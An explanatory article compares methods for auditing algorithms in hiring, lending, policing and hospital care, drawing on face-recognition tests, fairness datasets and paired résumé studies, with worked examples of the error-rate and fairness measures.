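# Auditing algorithms in hiring, lending, policing and clinical care: benchmarks, model inspection, participatory assessment and deployment monitoring compared

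## What an algorithm audit examines, and the measures it uses

An algorithm audit is a structured examination of a decision system against stated questions or standards. Employers, lenders, police forces and hospitals use algorithms to help decide whom to interview, lend to, search for or treat first, and auditors examine these systems for error, unfairness and harm. Auditors include company staff, hired consultants, regulators, journalists and academics. Their methods come from fields as different as housing discrimination research and the evaluation of medical tests, so two documents called audits may have very little in common.

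### Four typical systems

A hiring screen takes in a résumé and an application form. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives an example in which software sorts each applicant into a job category and passes the details to an algorithm for that category, which returns a score between 0 and 1. A cut-off turns the score into a recommendation, and a recruiter decides whom to call.

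A credit scoring model uses a person's borrowing history, such as missed payments, current debts and the age of the accounts, to produce a number that represents the chance of repayment. The lender compares this score with a cut-off or uses it to set the interest rate. For small loans, an applicant may be refused without any person reviewing the decision.

Police forces use at least two kinds of system. A face search compares a photograph of an unknown person with a stored collection, often mugshots, and returns the faces whose similarity passes a threshold. An officer then decides whether to follow up a match. A crime-risk score uses information such as age and past arrests to estimate the chance that a person will reoffend. A judge or an officer may consult the score.

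A hospital warning score estimates the risk that a patient will soon get much worse. It is based on pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results and similar data, and is updated as new readings arrive. When the score is above a threshold, the system alerts a nurse or doctor, who decides whether to examine the patient.

In each of these cases, a model produces a number, somebody chooses a threshold, and a person or an institution acts. Auditors who look only at the model can miss the threshold's large effect. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran Amazon's face search on members of Congress, the software wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers should have used the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for public safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used the product's default setting, 80%. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione,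 Barocas and Levy, 2021) recounts the dispute and concludes that audits are most meaningful when they assess a system under the conditions of actual use. That seems right, though a default is only indirect evidence of the setting police forces choose.

### From housing tests to algorithm audits

Civic groups and researchers in the United States began to measure discrimination together in the 1940s and 1950s. Vecchione and colleagues explain that information was these groups' main source of bargaining power because civil rights law did not yet protect the people facing discrimination. Fair housing groups later developed a more precise method, which Yinger describes in *Closed Doors, Opportunities Lost*. When a Black or Hispanic home-seeker complained that an agent had unfairly turned them away, the group sent a comparable white person to ask about the same house or flat. If the agent offered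 it to the white person, the group had evidence it could take to court.

Researchers saw that they could measure how common discrimination was by repeating this check over a sample of advertisements. In 1977, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored the first national survey of this kind, which comprised 3,264 audits in 40 metropolitan areas. About 300 white and 300 Black testers looked for housing in matched pairs, according to Wienk, Reid and colleagues (1979) in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets*. Tests of employers began separately in Britain. Riach and Rich, in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, credit the sociologist W. W. Daniel with the first tests by matched actors, published in 1968, and Jowell and Prescott-Clarke with the first matched written applications, in 1969.

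*Audit Studies* (Gaddis, 2018) defines an audit as a field experiment in which the researcher randomises one or more characteristics of real or invented people, sends those people out into the world, and measures the effect on some outcome.

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed using the method on internet platforms. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard had already searched Google for more than 2,000 real people's names and found that advertisements hinting at an arrest record were up to 25% more likely to appear beside names that suggested a Black person. Sandvig and colleagues saw that auditing platforms has a different purpose. A housing study estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords, none of whom matters much individually. An algorithm audit usually targets one company's product, which makes it closer to investigative journalism, and the company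 may fight back.

They set out five designs:

- reading the code;
- asking users what the platform has shown them;
- sending the platform automated queries;
- running programs that pose as users;
- recruiting people to act as testers.

Only the last two resemble the old experiments. Sandvig and colleagues admitted that they were stretching the word "audit". Vecchione and colleagues report that by 2021 people had stretched it further, to cover almost any empirical study of an algorithm.

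Some scholars have tried to narrow the term. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) defines an algorithm audit as a test from outside, by repeated queries, without direct access to the system's internals. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) drops the restriction on access but requires independence from the engineers who built the system, a specific target, stated expectations to measure it against, and the aim of holding somebody to account. The first definition suits search engines but fits credit scores and hospital software poorly, because the most informative evidence about them is often in the model's inputs or the institution's own records, which outside queries can't reach. The broad definition at the head of this section includes both outside testing and the examination of inputs and records.

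### Who audits, and what they can see

An audit may be done by the system's owner, by an auditor the owner hires, or by outsiders with no contract. Papers label these auditors inconsistently. Cen and Alur call a hired auditor "external" and reserve "third-party" for people the company did not hire, such as regulators and journalists, whereas Birhane and colleagues call anyone with a contract "internal". Accountants separate first-, second- and third-party audits, and Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Outsider Oversight* that investigations by journalists and academics do not conventionally count as audits under that scheme. Asking who chose the auditor, who paid, and who controlled publication is safer than relying on the label.

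Those three facts affect what the public learns. For example, HireVue, which sells hiring software, engaged the consultancy ORCAA to audit its product. Conflicting accounts of the audit followed, which Raji and colleagues blame on HireVue's control over publication. Outside auditors are free of that control, but they struggle to get information and, as Birhane and colleagues point out, have little protection if the company retaliates or attacks their methods.

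Access comes in roughly four levels.

An auditor with black-box access can submit inputs and see the outputs, but cannot inspect the model or its data. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car without taking it apart, and argue that every auditor should have at least this much access. It lets the auditor test the same model that the company will release, including in situations that have not yet arisen. It does not show what the developers intended or whether they worked carefully.

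Records of decisions list the people the system assessed, their scores, the decisions, and sometimes what happened to those people later. The records describe real cases, but the auditor cannot choose which ones. Their usual weakness is missing information. For example, an employer that never asked applicants about race cannot supply selection rates by race, and New York's rules for bias audits of hiring tools forbid auditors to infer the missing data.

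An auditor with access to the model and code can examine how the model calculates its outputs and what the developers trained it to predict or promote. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, whose ranking formula around 2017 gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists later found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who could see the formula could have questioned that weight early on. Sandvig and colleagues are sceptical about reading code, because no programmer writes a line telling the computer to discriminate by race, and harm may arise only when the code runs on particular data. Their objection applies most to the sprawling software of a large platform, and less to a credit score with a few dozen inputs, which is much easier to read.

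An auditor can examine training data to see whether a group has few examples or the labels are suspect. But developers can build many models from the same data, and those models may differ in accuracy and fairness. An auditor who has only the data can therefore identify possible problems with a system, but can't determine how it behaves.

Unlike other auditors, regulators can compel disclosure. The DRCF is a forum of four British regulators, which cover competition, finance, data protection and communications. *Auditing algorithms*, its discussion paper, lists their powers. For instance, the competition authority can request data and code from businesses, and the financial regulator can commission a report from a "skilled person".

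### The basic measures

Most of the numbers in audit reports come from one small table. Suppose a system examines 1,000 people, of whom 500 are true cases. A true case could be a hospital patient who deteriorates, a job applicant who would do the job well, or, for a crime-risk score, a person who goes on to offend. The system flags 350 of the true cases and 100 of the other 500 people.

| | True case | Not a true case | Total |
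|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 | 100 | 450 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 400 | 550 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. The hospital's score would flag 350 of 500 deteriorating patients, a sensitivity of 0.70, so it would miss three in ten.

The false positive rate is the number of people the system wrongly flags divided by the number of people who are not true cases, which in this table is 100 / 500, or 0.20. Readers often mistake it for the share of flags that are wrong, which is 100 / 450, or 0.22.

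Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases, here 350 / 450 = 0.78. This is the figure that matters to a nurse who has just got an alert or a person the police have just stopped.

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the system recommends or approves. If the table describes a hiring screen where a flag means "invite to interview", the rate is 450 / 1,000 = 0.45.

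The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose a second group of 1,000 applicants includes only 200 true cases, and the screen has the same sensitivity and false positive rate as it did for the first group. It would recommend 140 of the 200 true cases and 160 of the other 800 applicants, a selection rate of 0.30. Dividing this by the first group's rate of 0.45 gives an impact ratio of 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact.

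The screen makes errors at the same rates in both groups, but the second group's impact ratio fails the rule of thumb and its positive predictive value is 140 / 300, or 0.47, compared with 0.78 for the first group. These results differ only because the proportion of true cases differs between the groups. When that proportion differs, an imperfect system cannot in general satisfy every measure of fairness at once. The audit's results therefore depend heavily on whether the figures of 500 and 200 are right, and in hiring those figures rest on somebody's judgement of who "would do the job well".

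For systems that give a probability, calibration is agreement between predicted risk and the observed frequency of the event. If a hospital's score assigns a 30% risk to each of 200 patients, about 60 of them should deteriorate. The table allows a crude check. In it, 78% of flagged people and 27% of unflagged people (150 / 550) are true cases, so a system that assigned those risks to the two groups would be calibrated on this population. It would still miss 150 true cases, so good calibration does not guarantee good sensitivity.

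Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 750 / 1,000 here. It is a poor guide when true cases are rare. If one patient in twenty deteriorates, a score that never raises an alert is 95% accurate.

All of these figures are also measured at a single threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and usually the sensitivity too, which is why Amazon and the ACLU could describe the same product so differently.

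The measures differ in the information they require. Selection rates and impact ratios need only the decisions and each person's group. The rest need the true outcome of each case, which is often unknown. For example, a lender does not learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. This partly explains why audits of hiring tools report selection rates much more often than error rates.

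Small samples also make these measures less precise. With 500 true cases, a measured sensitivity of 0.70 has a margin of error of about plus or minus four percentage points. With 20 true cases, as may easily happen for a minority group in one hospital, the margin is about twenty points. Cen and Alur propose that auditors treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, which they compare to legal procedure. If the system is presumed to comply with the law, whoever disputes this must produce strong enough evidence against it, so a small sample favours the company. If the presumption is reversed, a small sample counts against the company. A legislator or regulator has to choose the presumption, because statistics cannot settle which one is proper.

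### What auditors may ask

Much confusion about audits comes from answers to one question that people take for answers to another. At least six are in play.

1. Is the system accurate? An auditor compares its outputs with the truth.
2. Do groups fare differently? The difference may lie in error rates, in selection rates or in both.
3. Does a protected trait, such as race or sex, cause the difference? A hiring screen may select fewer women because it reacts to signs of sex, or because it rewards unbroken employment, which fewer women have.
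4. Why does the model do it? The cause may be its prediction target, its inputs or the data from which it learned.
5. What happens to people as a result? An alert that every nurse ignores changes nothing, however accurate it is.
6. Should the system exist?

A company can use a good result on one of these questions to deflect another. The face recognition company Clearview AI advertised its product as "100% accurate across all demographic groups", citing the ACLU's testing method. Raji and colleagues point out that this claim did not address the legal challenges over how the company had obtained its images of faces. The claim, even if true, was relevant to the first two questions, but the lawsuits were about the last.

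Funda (2025), in *A systematic review of algorithm auditing processes to assess bias and risks*, sorts audit techniques into benchmarking, model inspection, participatory assessment and deployment monitoring. These categories are adequate for organizing the evidence if they are broadened slightly.

Tests on prepared cases include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of cases with known answers, and paired tests, which use cases that are alike in everything but one signal. Benchmarks measure accuracy, and differences in accuracy between groups, under test conditions. Paired tests give the most direct evidence of whether the signal causes a different result. In model inspection, auditors examine a model's target, training data, inputs, code or internal calculation. This is the main way to explain why a disparity arises. Evidence from systems in use comes from past records, deployment monitoring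 (repeated measurement while the system runs) and studies of the whole decision process. It helps show how groups fare in practice and what happens to people afterwards. In participatory assessment, people affected by a system, or its daily users, help to choose the questions, supply evidence or judge the findings. They may point to harms that no one thought to measure, and they have an obvious claim to be heard on whether the system should exist.

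"Governance audits", which check whether an organisation has the right policies and followed them, are common but don't fit neatly into any of the families. The DRCF paper separates them from empirical and technical audits. A lender can have flawless documents and still use a score that works badly, so a governance audit provides at best indirect evidence on any of the six questions.

### What reviews of the literature have found

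In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) screened more than 500 papers and kept 62 that investigated a public algorithmic system for harmful behaviour. Of these, 29 dealt with what Bandy calls distortion, as when a search engine favours certain news outlets, and 21 with discrimination. Search engines (25 studies), advertising (12) and recommendation systems (8) received the most attention, and Bandy found code audits under-explored. This emphasis probably reflects access more than importance, since anyone can query a search engine but a bank's credit model is not open to the public. The categories also need some caution, because Bandy and a second reader agreed only moderately when they first sorted a sample of the papers, and they had to revise the scheme before their classifications matched.

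Birhane and colleagues searched more broadly, gathering 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, some of which discuss auditing without carrying out an audit. They also examined the work of journalists, civil society groups, regulators, consultancies and law firms. Their main finding is that only some audits lead to a consequence such as a redesign, a product recall or a new rule. However, their academic sample comes from computing conferences and leaves out economics, sociology and general science journals, where much of the work on lending, hiring and hospitals probably appears. The count is therefore weak evidence of how often people have audited such systems.

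Funda narrowed 467 records to 22 studies, and criticised one-off assessments, scarce participation by affected communities and the small number of corrections after audits. Other authors also report the first two problems. The review is a weak measure of the field because its table of the 22 studies includes a survey of university students' use of AI, a review of AI teaching in primary schools and a method for predicting financial distress, none of which is an audit. Its figures for improvements after audits are also too doubtful to use. For example, it cites a paper as evidence of a correction to predictive policing software, but its table lists that paper as an interview study of New York's hiring law.

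## Benchmarks: measuring error rates on a fixed test set

In a benchmark test, an auditor runs a system on a fixed set of cases with known answers and counts the errors. The auditor can do this before anyone uses the system on the public, and can repeat the test on a later version or a rival product because the cases stay the same.

### The procedure

A recent British test shows the steps. Police across the UK search the Police National Database, a shared intelligence system, to identify people whose faces appear in images from security cameras, doorbells and phones. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, asked the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute, to test Cognitec's search software. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the method and results.

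The auditor first chooses a test population that resembles the people the system will be used on, with enough members of each group to compare. NPL used 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76 from acting agencies and the police cadets, including 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 White people. A sample in proportion to the census would have included about 16 Black people, far too few for comparison.

Each case needs an answer the auditor can trust. Such answers were easy to get for a face test because the photographers knew who was in each picture. They are harder to get for a diagnosis, on which doctors may disagree, or for a refused loan, which the applicant never had the chance to repay. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 audit practitioners and found that many struggled to get good data.

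The auditor should fix the decision threshold before seeing the results, preferably at the setting people use in practice. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to pick one that makes the system look good or bad. Publishing figures for several thresholds, as NPL did for five, is a reasonable alternative.

Then the auditor runs the system. NPL used the volunteers' photographs to search a database of about 180,000 mugshots. In 3,513 searches the database included a mugshot of the volunteer, and the correct response was to return it. In another 3,914 it did not, so the correct response was to return nobody. If the software could not process a photograph, NPL treated the search as having returned nobody. Without such a rule, a system could improve its score by rejecting difficult cases.

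The next step is to break the errors down by group and by combinations of groups, because an average for one group can hide large differences within it. At a threshold of 0.8, the software wrongly returned somebody in 5.5% of searches for Black people who were not in the database, but the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

Finally, the auditor states the uncertainty. The 9.9% figure has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate is plausibly between about 5% and 15%. The range is wide because only 60 Black women took part. Taking more photographs of the same women would help little, since software that confuses a woman with a stranger once will probably do it again.

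### How many cases a subgroup needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know a warning score's sensitivity in one group of patients. It expects about 0.80 and wants a margin of error of 0.05 at 95% confidence. The margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the sensitivity and n is the number of true cases. Solving for n gives 1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05², or about 246 true cases. Only patients with the condition provide information about sensitivity, so if 2% of patients have it, the hospital needs records for about 12,300 patients from that group alone.

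Comparing two groups takes more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 between sensitivities near 0.80, the hospital would need about 1,000 true cases in each group, which means 50,000 patients per group at the same 2% prevalence. Few hospitals have that many patients in a minority group, let alone in a narrower subgroup such as older Black women without insurance.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that auditors who compare a single number with a fixed cut-off raise false alarms about small groups, where the numbers are noisy, and overlook real gaps in large groups that fall just inside the cut-off. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and show the smallest gap the data could reveal.

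*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) examined how subgroup audits of clinical risk models fail. The team generated artificial records for 16 prediction tasks, such as sepsis and stroke, with 12,000 patients each. Every patient had 15 characteristics, including race, sex, age, income and insurance. Because the team had built the disparities into the data, it could check whether an audit found them. The main measure was the larger of two gaps between groups, in sensitivity and in false positive rate. To test a gap, the team shuffled the group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome and counted how often chance produced a gap as large.

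The size of a gap was a poor guide to whether the test would detect it. The average gap by race was 0.27 and was statistically significant in 11 of the 16 tasks, while the gap by food security was only 0.19 but significant in all 16. The smallest racial group had only about nine true cases, compared with 123 in the smaller food-security group. The gap by age, 0.11, was never significant, but with about 30 true cases in the smallest age group, the test could reliably detect only gaps of 0.33 or more. Reporting "no significant difference by age" would therefore be accurate but misleading.

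Roy and colleagues recommend printing the smallest detectable gap beside every result. This takes little effort, and there seems to be no good argument against it. Their estimate of the sample size an audit needs is less reliable. They write that about 8,000 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05, but in their own simulations the chance was 73% at that size and 88% at 12,000.

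They also tested the later stages of an audit. Setting a separate threshold for each group reduced the gap in all 48 trial runs, while recalibrating the scores for each group did so in only 19. A diagnostic tool correctly identified the cause of a disparity in all 144 controlled cases. When the team set it to examine the wrong inputs, it missed the true cause in all 48 runs and reported no material disparity in 36 of them. A monitor for changes over time detected 40 of 48 planted changes at its middle setting, with 27 false alarms. The team released the code, so anyone can rerun the study. But because the patients are invented, the gaps can't be used to estimate those in real hospitals.

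### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known benchmark of face software, used a small test set and a simple task. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. With a dermatologist's help, they labelled each face by sex and skin type. They then submitted the photographs to products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female.

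Overall accuracy ranged from 88% to 94%. No product's error rate exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but the rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. The test set contained about 270 darker-skinned women, so the margin of error was five or six points, which is small compared with these gaps.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data and improved its classifier, and IBM had introduced a new model with different training data. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. It was higher at two companies that the first study had not named, 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos, a smaller vendor.

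The comparison suggests that public naming sped up the repairs, though five companies is a small sample. The named companies also knew what kind of test they would face. Guessing a person's sex is a different task from finding that person among thousands of mugshots, so these error rates are weak evidence about the accuracy of police searches.

### The American tests

Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* credits Gender Shades with prompting the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test identification algorithms for demographic differences in 2019. NIST ran nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images of over 8 million people. NIST (2019) found that, in database searches, only some algorithms gave high false positive rates, and the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

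NIST still runs these tests on images it hides from developers. *FRTE Demographics* describes its current method for testing algorithms that compare two photographs. Testers set each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people overall. They measure the rate of wrong matches for pairs of the same sex, age group and region of birth, since two young men from one region are harder to tell apart than a young man and an old woman.

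The differences remain large. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a June presentation by a NIST scientist, shows one algorithm's results for men aged 20 to 35. With the same threshold for both groups, the algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana, a fifteenfold difference. According to NIST, false match rates differ between groups even in excellent photographs, perhaps because the training images included too few people from some groups. Missed matches depend much more on the quality of the photograph, such as whether dark skin is poorly lit.

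The gap in error rates between groups can sound more or less alarming depending on whether it is given as a ratio or an absolute difference. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that false positive rates in NIST's tests are often over 100 times higher for the worst-served group than for the best-served, while the absolute difference is often below one percentage point. A tiny false positive rate matters more when one search involves millions of comparisons.

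### How the threshold changes the gap

NPL's results for the Police National Database show how much error rates depend on the threshold. NPL measured sensitivity using searches for people in the database, and false positive rates using searches for people not in it.

| Threshold | Sensitivity, everyone | False positive rate, everyone | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
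| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.70, the rate for Black women is 60 points above the rate for White people, and about six times as high. At 0.80, the difference is only 10 points, but the ratio is about 250. That ratio is nearly meaningless because the 0.04% rate for White people represents about one false match in 1,600 searches. At 0.90, there is no gap in false positives. An advocate on either side could choose a row and a measure that support their case.

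Raising the threshold also creates a gap in sensitivity. At 0.90, sensitivity is 97.9% for Asian people, 91.3% for White people and 86.9% for Black people (83.0% for Black men). *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports that at least six of the most accurate algorithms in NIST's 2019 study had more false positives for Black men than for White men at one threshold, and fewer at another.

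The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the police's operating setting the search finds the right person over 99% of the time. In NPL's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps in false positives appear. The Home Office's description of these gaps as arising "in a limited set of circumstances" seems generous.

A false positive puts the person whose mugshot comes up at risk. NPL therefore estimated who these people would be if the photographs police searched with matched the demographic mix of the people they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, White men would make up 29% of the wrongly returned top matches, Asian men 27% and Black women 9%. NPL concluded that the choice of whom to search for can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias. This is true of the totals, but the arrest figures it used were 69% White men, 7% Asian men and 1% Black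 women, so Asian men's share of the wrong matches would be almost four times their share of arrests, and Black women's about nine times.

### Two tests of one live system

Essex Police use software from the Israeli company Corsight to compare faces in live footage of crowds with a watchlist. An early assessment by the force cited a similarity threshold of 0.6 as equitable. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, campaigners pointed out that the figure came from NPL's test of a different company's product. Similarity scores from different products are not on the same scale, so the figure could not be applied to Corsight's software.

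The force then commissioned two tests of its own system. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the software on street footage from 2022, in which the same 401 volunteers each walked past police cameras about ten times. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised them 89% of the time. The University of Cambridge sent 188 actors past working police cameras in Chelmsford. Biometric Update reports that, at the same threshold, the system identified only 50.7% of those on the watchlist.

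The difference of 38 points is much larger than any gap between groups that NPL found at this threshold. The cause might be the cameras, the light, the way people walked or the software version. NPL filmed on bright, sunny days and told its volunteers not to look down at their phones. Even so, sensitivity ranged from 84% to 93% between filming days.

The two studies appear to disagree on false alerts, but both recorded very few. NPL used a watchlist of 180,000 faces, at least ten times a realistic size, to produce more errors. At a threshold of 50, ten volunteers set off 21 false alerts. The rate was 2.67% for Black women and zero for White people, and the differences between groups were statistically significant. At 55, three people, none of them White, set off seven false alerts. NPL found no significant difference and classed the system as equitable at that setting, although it acknowledged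 that there were too few alerts to reveal any variation.

This is the problem Roy and colleagues describe. At 55, the estimated rate for Black women was 0.83%, with an equally large standard error. Scaled to a watchlist of 18,000, this is about 1 in 1,200, just under the limit of 1 in 1,000 that national police guidance suggests. The test doesn't show a gap at 55, but it is also only weak evidence that there is none.

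Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people the system misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. If errors were unrelated to race, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. The Cambridge team also found that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants correctly. NPL found a similar pattern, with the highest rate for Black men, but the difference was not significant.

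Essex Police paused deployments after the Cambridge results, and Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that they have resumed. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) defends the threshold of 55 and states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That is an overstatement, because one study found a suspicious pattern in six errors and the other found a clear gap at a slightly lower threshold.

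### Adult, German Credit and COMPAS

In much academic research on fairness, researchers train their own models on a public data set, apply a correction and compare the errors before and after, rather than testing deployed systems. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Fabris and colleagues surveyed more than 200 data sets and found that the three most popular were Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. All three are seriously flawed as evidence about any lender or court.

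The Adult dataset comes from a 1994 US census survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, which lenders can find out without the survey. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) shows that this cut-off distorts the results. It fell at the 76th percentile of income for the whole population, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Because so few people in these two groups count as high earners, a model can be quite accurate for them by predicting "low" almost every time. When Ding and colleagues moved the cut-off, the measured benefits of fairness corrections changed.

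The German Credit dataset holds records of 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. Grömping (2019, *South German Credit Data*) traced the file to its origins and found that the widely used version described many of its categories wrongly. One code covers both single men and women who are not single, so researchers who tried to compare men with women were often comparing other groups. The file also has a far higher share of bad loans than the bank's actual lending did, and it contains no refused applicants.

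The news organisation ProPublica compiled the COMPAS file of risk scores and arrest records from Broward County, Florida, for its 2016 study of the score. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a processing error that kept too many reoffenders in the file and raised its two-year reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. More seriously, the file records new arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers who treat such files as generic test problems ignore these errors and the way courts use the scores. A method that narrows a gap in error rates on this file may therefore be fitting one county's policing patterns.

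These files are still useful for teaching or for checking that code runs. A bank that wants to know whether its model is fair has to test it on its own applicants.

### Comparability and its limits

Benchmarks allow fair, inexpensive comparisons between systems. For example, before police began to use the replacement for the Cognitec software, the Home Office had the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) test it on the same volunteers' photographs. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) reports that the new algorithm made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on that product's scale, and that gaps appeared only outside that range. The new algorithm is plainly better on these photographs, but because it can pass the test without error, the test can no longer show where it would fail.

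Police pictures are often worse than the volunteers' photographs, which were mostly sharp and well posed. A doorbell camera may catch half a face at night. The real database is also much bigger, with about 19 million images against 180,000 in the test. For the live cameras, NPL assumed that a low false positive rate rises in proportion to the number of stored faces. If that also held for Cognitec's software, the rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would become roughly 20%. This extrapolation is crude because the mix of faces also differs, but it suggests that error rates in real searches are higher than the published ones. Hospital scores have a similar weakness when used on patients unlike those in the developer's tests.

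A benchmark of software also leaves out the people who use it. The Home Office relies on a trained operator and an investigating officer to check every match, and NPL tested neither. Wilding and Booth describe a man whom police arrested for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after face search software wrongly matched him to another person of South Asian heritage. This case shows that the checks can fail, but not how often they do.

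A test result can also go out of date when the system or its setting changes, and it doesn't oblige anyone to act. In 2020, Cognitec released the version that NPL tested. It has updated the software several times since, but police were still using the old version in 2025, for about 25,000 searches a month. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces pressed to use a system they knew to be biased because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only days before the results became public. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had mentioned the problem, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police.

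## Paired tests: changing only the name, race or sex in an application

Hiring rarely has the known correct answers that a benchmark needs to count errors, but a paired test does not need them. It compares pairs of applications that are alike except for a signal of race or sex, such as the name. An average difference in results over many pairs must be an effect of that signal, whether or not either applicant deserved to succeed.

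### The calculation

Suppose an auditor sends six résumés to a screening program, each under two names, one that suggests a White applicant and one that suggests a Black applicant. The program scores each version out of ten, as in these invented results.

| Résumé | White name | Black name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
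| 6 | 9 | 6 | +3 |

The estimate is the mean difference, (1/n) × Σ(Wᵢ − Bᵢ), where Wᵢ and Bᵢ are the two scores for résumé i and n is the number of pairs. Here it is 3 / 6, or half a point in favour of White names.

An auditor who tested only the first résumé would have reported a penalty for Black names, but the third résumé favoured them. Results within a pair can differ for reasons unrelated to the name. A human employer may fill the vacancy between the two applications, and some software scores the same document differently on different runs. If the auditor randomises the order, these accidents affect both names equally often and cancel out over many pairs, but six pairs are too few. The half-point gap has a margin of error of about two points either way, which would fall to about 0.15 with 600 pairs and the same spread of differences.

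Many screens give only a yes or no. The gap in success rates is then (b − c) / n, where b is the number of pairs in which only the White name succeeds, c is the number in which only the Black name does, and n is the total number of pairs. Pairs in which both names get the same answer don't count toward b or c. McNemar's test is a standard way to check whether b and c are further apart than they would be if a coin toss had decided which name succeeded in each of the remaining pairs.

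### Tests of employers

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) reports the best-known field experiment. The researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They chose first names that were distinctive of one racial group in Massachusetts birth records, asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped the names that people did not associate with that group. Most employers received four different résumés, two with White names and two with Black names. The researchers assigned the names at random, so other differences between the résumés evened out over the sample.

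Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. This gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the effect of eight extra years of experience. Better credentials raised the callback rate by 2.3 points for applicants with White names but by only 0.5 points for those with Black names.

The results for individual advertisements show again why a single test is unreliable. For 88% of advertisements, the employer treated the two groups equally, usually by calling nobody. Of the remaining employers, 111 favoured the White names and 46 favoured the Black names. An auditor who tested only one of those 46 would have got the direction of discrimination wrong.

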